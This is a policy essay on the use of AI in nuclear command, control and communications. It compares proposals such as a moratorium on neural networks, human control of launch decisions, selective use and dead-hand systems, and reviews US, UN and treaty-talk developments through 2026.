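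The case for machine command is strongest when no person could act in time and a mistake would do limited harm. A ship under attack, for example, may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile. Unpredictability is a weaker objection there, though the Patriot shootdowns show that even defensive fire can kill friendly forces. It is a strong objection in nuclear command, where a mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible, even though humans also make mistakes. It is less helpful for settling how far AI should support the people who decide.

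### A moratorium on neural networks

In 2023, Saltini called for a moratorium on neural networks in critical NC3 systems, writing for the European Leadership Network, a think tank. She imagines a war over Taiwan in 2029 in which an American detection system, trained on synthetic data but with a perfect record on test launches, reports a salvo of Chinese submarine-launched missiles. An operator looks at the findings but has no time to verify them, and the United States launches a counterattack. The missiles never existed, and some people later blame an unusual combination of a submarine drill and odd atmospheric conditions for the false alarm.

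Saltini favors a pause because neural networks are opaque, can be confidently wrong, are open to tampering and deception, and have little real data to learn from. She acknowledges that the existing warning software, which follows written rules, also performs poorly in unpredictable situations. But operators have decades of experience with it. A pause would let them keep relying on that experience while researchers study neural networks, and it would give the nuclear powers time to agree on rules.

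Saltini cites the 1992 US moratorium on nuclear tests as a precedent for a moratorium on neural networks. The test moratorium encouraged work on computer simulations and on experiments without a nuclear explosion, which made it easier for the United States to support a test-ban treaty. Ideally all nine nuclear-armed states would join a moratorium on neural networks, but she suggests that the five recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty start the talks.

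The main weakness of the comparison is verification. Other countries can detect most nuclear explosions with seismometers, but they cannot see what a computer is running. Lin argues that even on-site inspections would help little, because a government could easily disguise the purpose of its code. He concludes that countries should not rely on such agreements to protect their forces from an adversary's AI. A country that kept an unreliable network out of its own warning system would still have fewer false alarms, whatever its rivals did.

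The moratorium also has no clear end point. Saltini writes that it should last until the technology is "fully explainable", which may never happen. Elsewhere she would accept either robust criteria for deployment or substantial improvements in interpretability and reliability, and governments could claim to have met those conditions fairly soon. A moratorium on critical NC3 systems would also not cover intelligence and targeting software such as Maven, which can influence the same decisions.

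### Human control of the launch decision

The US–China statement of November 2024 is narrower. In it, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026) says this is the issue most people think of first: whether leaders might let a machine decide to start a nuclear war. The best argument for limiting the rule to this decision is that it is simple, covers the most dangerous use, and leaves each country free to use AI wherever else it helps. Leaders also have a selfish reason to keep the rule, since few would want to give up their own authority.

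Britain has similarly promised "human political control" over its weapons, and France has endorsed human control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out nuclear decisions. The French wording is broader because it covers the information that leaders receive.

Lin shows how little the narrow version requires. In his example, AI runs the entire chain from satellite and radar data to a high-confidence recommendation, and the only human involved is the national leader who says yes or no. The leader technically controls the decision but has only the information the machine provides. Lin prefers terms such as "meaningful human control", which also lack a precise definition but at least prompt people to ask what the human is supposed to contribute.

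Control of the launch decision also does not settle how much the weapon may do by itself afterwards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* identifies NC3 and autonomous nuclear-weapon systems as the two most likely uses of AI in this field in the near or medium term. A president could order the launch of a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would then navigate by itself for days. This would be consistent with the statement even if the drone's software made a serious mistake on the way.

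The statement is not binding, and as of September 2025 Shanahan found no mention of further US–China talks on AI in the White House's AI Action Plan or the accompanying orders. Lawfare (2023) describes such promises in general as "time and circumstance dependent". The US military had little interest in autonomous nuclear weapons partly because it did not see other nuclear powers building them, and that could change.

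### Caution across the whole information chain

Shanahan, who set up the Pentagon's first operational AI programme before retiring from the Air Force, thinks automated launch is the easy part of the problem because the danger is obvious. He worries more about information that reaches a leader after passing through AI systems that no one thinks of as nuclear. For example, a language model might summarise reports of foreign troop movements for a conventional planning staff. An analyst could use the summary in a wider assessment, and nuclear planners could use that assessment without knowing that AI had been used to produce it.

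He wants governments to study all the systems that might have this kind of influence, from sensors to office software, and to tell senior leaders what they find. He would require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and he wants independent testers to try to make the systems fail. If the combined effects are bad enough, he would accept bans on particular uses. He also wants people to set firm limits on AI agents, but he warns that it's much harder to enforce prohibitions on an agent than to direct it to a particular task.

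This position fits the evidence on automation bias and on the Minab strike better than a rule that covers only launch decisions, because people can approve a bad option after earlier errors have narrowed what they see. It also allows for AI in warhead design, weapon safety and scientific work, where Shanahan expects high value and little risk. He concedes that humans "will forever remain highly fallible", and he is as wary of people who dismiss machines as of people who trust them too much.

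Labeling reports that involve AI is informative when few of them do. If 95% do, the labels would give a president almost no help in deciding which reports to doubt. A record of which conclusions rest on a model's output alone and which have independent support would be more useful. Keeping that record accurate during a crisis would take time and staff, and commanders would be short of both.

### Selective use

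Lin wants governments to judge each use of AI separately. He sees machine learning as another way to program computers, which the nuclear enterprise already uses everywhere. He considers AI absurd for the launch decision and uncontroversial for completing words in a report. Other uses fall in between, such as predicting when parts will fail and planning a cruise missile's route. AI could also strengthen human control, for example by recognising authorised staff from the way they walk, or by flagging signs that someone with access to nuclear weapons has become unreliable, for a person to review.

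He proposes six signs of a lower-risk use. The table gives a rough idea of how three uses compare.

| Sign of lower risk | Predicting part failures | Combining warning data | Recommending a response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistakes do little harm | Usually | No | No |
| Companies do something similar | Yes | Partly | Hardly |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Minutes at most | Minutes at most |
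| The right answer is clear | Yes, once a part fails or lasts | For test launches, but not for attacks | No |
| Work can continue without the AI | Yes | If operators still receive the raw data | If staff still practise |
| Someone can limit the damage independently | Yes, by inspecting parts | If other sensors report in time | Only before the leader acts on it |

Lin does not combine the six criteria into one score, because they measure different things, but he thinks a use makes more sense the more of them it meets. This could mislead a planner who simply counts, because a system might meet five and still be unacceptable if it fails the one requiring that mistakes do little harm. The criteria work better as questions for an approval board, which could refuse a system that seriously fails any of them.

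They also have to cover systems outside the nuclear enterprise. In another of Lin's examples, an AI has authority to attack satellites with conventional weapons. An adversary that uses the same satellites for conventional and nuclear forces might see the attack as a threat to its nuclear deterrent. The AI would then have raised the risk of nuclear war without having any role in nuclear command.

Others favour selective use for different reasons. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) argues that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and helping a country's forces survive a first strike. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a crisis might escalate, while people keep control of launch decisions. Planners could do this in peacetime, when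 they have time to question the output. In simulated crises, however, models have often given different answers to the same question from one run to the next. Such a model may help a staff find possibilities it had missed, but it is a poor basis for predicting what an adversary will do.

### A dead hand

Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union deployed a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to make sure it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. According to Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, the system monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official operating it, so a person still made the final decision.

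The American defence analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a dead hand of its own to deter a nuclear attack on Washington. The strongest form of their case is that it would reduce pressure on leaders. A president who fears dying before ordering retaliation has a reason to launch on the first warning. If retaliation is certain, the president can wait to see whether the warning is real, and an enemy gains less by trying to kill the leadership first. A system that waits for nuclear explosions on American soil would also act on much better evidence than one that responds to an infrared signal.

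Lin writes that no one has seriously proposed entrusting the launch decision to a computer. A dead hand comes close, although its supporters could reply that people make the decision in advance and the machine only carries it out. The machine would still have to detect when the launch conditions had been met. Those conditions would involve an event that has never happened, possibly during a cyberattack or a large power failure that cut communications and disabled sensors. Written rules would be easier to inspect than a neural network, but the system would still act on false inputs that met the rules.

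The United States also has safer ways to get most of the same benefit. Missile submarines can survive an attack on Washington, and a president can arrange in advance for other officials to take over. The case for a dead hand would be stronger if AI made submarines easy to find, a possibility that worries both Lin and Shanahan. A country that lost confidence in its submarines might automate retaliation out of fear, even though the available AI had become no more reliable.

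### Why states may want to automate threats

Schwartz and Horowitz are concerned about a more aggressive use. Nuclear threats often lack credibility because carrying them out would invite retaliation and break a strong norm against using nuclear weapons. A leader can make a threat more believable by giving up the power to back down. In their survey experiment, members of the British parliament and the general public read a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to help. Respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia had automated it.

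Suppose a government regards abandoning an ally as a loss of 1 and a nuclear attack as a loss of 50. It should back down if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 2% if it stands firm. It might put that chance at 1% if a human leader still has to give the order, and at 20% if a machine will launch automatically, so only the automatic threat would make it back down, even though the weapons are the same.

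The threat is credible because no one can stop the launch once NATO troops arrive, but this also makes a false alarm much more dangerous, since no one could intervene if the software mistook an exercise or a refugee convoy for NATO troops. An error-prone system is also a weaker threat, because a target that expects to be attacked by mistake has less reason to comply. The government making the threat would therefore want to persuade its opponent that the system was both automatic and accurate. It would have trouble proving either, for the same reason that inspectors could not verify an agreement to restrict AI.

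The experiment shows how people respond to an imaginary threat, which may differ from how a government would act in a real crisis. It also isn't evidence that Russia plans to build such a system. But it identifies a motive that doesn't depend on AI being a better commander than a person. Some leaders might want to automate a launch because the machine would do what a sensible person would refuse to do.

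### Law and policy

American assurances that a human will stay in the loop for nuclear decisions have limits. The State Department's Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy originally included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, but Shanahan notes that the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. For autonomous weapons in general, Lin points to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". That standard leaves officials to decide which level is appropriate for each weapon.

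Two U.S. Senate bills define autonomous weapons differently, and neither is law. S.4697 covers a weapon that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human involvement. Read literally, this could include an armed drone that finds targets on its own but waits for a person to fire. S.4656 covers weapons that can both select and engage targets, and expressly includes those that a human operator supervises. A Patriot battery in automatic mode appears to fit both definitions.

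The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command on 1 December 2025. It demands "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until countries have eliminated the weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against the resolution. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed it or abstained, which means that China abstained.

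Britain, France and the United States had promised human control but voted against a resolution demanding it. One possible reason is that the resolution covers whole command and communications systems, not only the launch decision. It also links the demand to nuclear disarmament, and the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) opens by stating that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use. General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, and RSIS considers this one useful mainly as a basis for further talks.

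Those talks still lack the countries that matter most, the nuclear powers. *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (Periódico Zócalo, 2026) reports that in early December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons asked all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. Those states did not attend the meeting.

A separate UN process covers military AI more broadly. The General Assembly approved a resolution on the subject on the same day in 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia among those opposed. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the resolution led to a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN gathering on military AI and international security. The UN announced a further initiative in October, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle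 the military uses of AI* (2026).

Negotiations on autonomous weapons have gone furthest. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 countries that were ready to use the text under discussion as a basis for negotiations (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). At a conference in Geneva in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026).

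The conference ended on 21 November with a promise to develop new rules within two years. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement leaves open whether the new rules will be binding. Deen's headline calls this a dead end, while a diplomat at the talks said that a binding protocol was still possible. The talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons, so even a binding protocol would probably leave AI in nuclear command to national policy.
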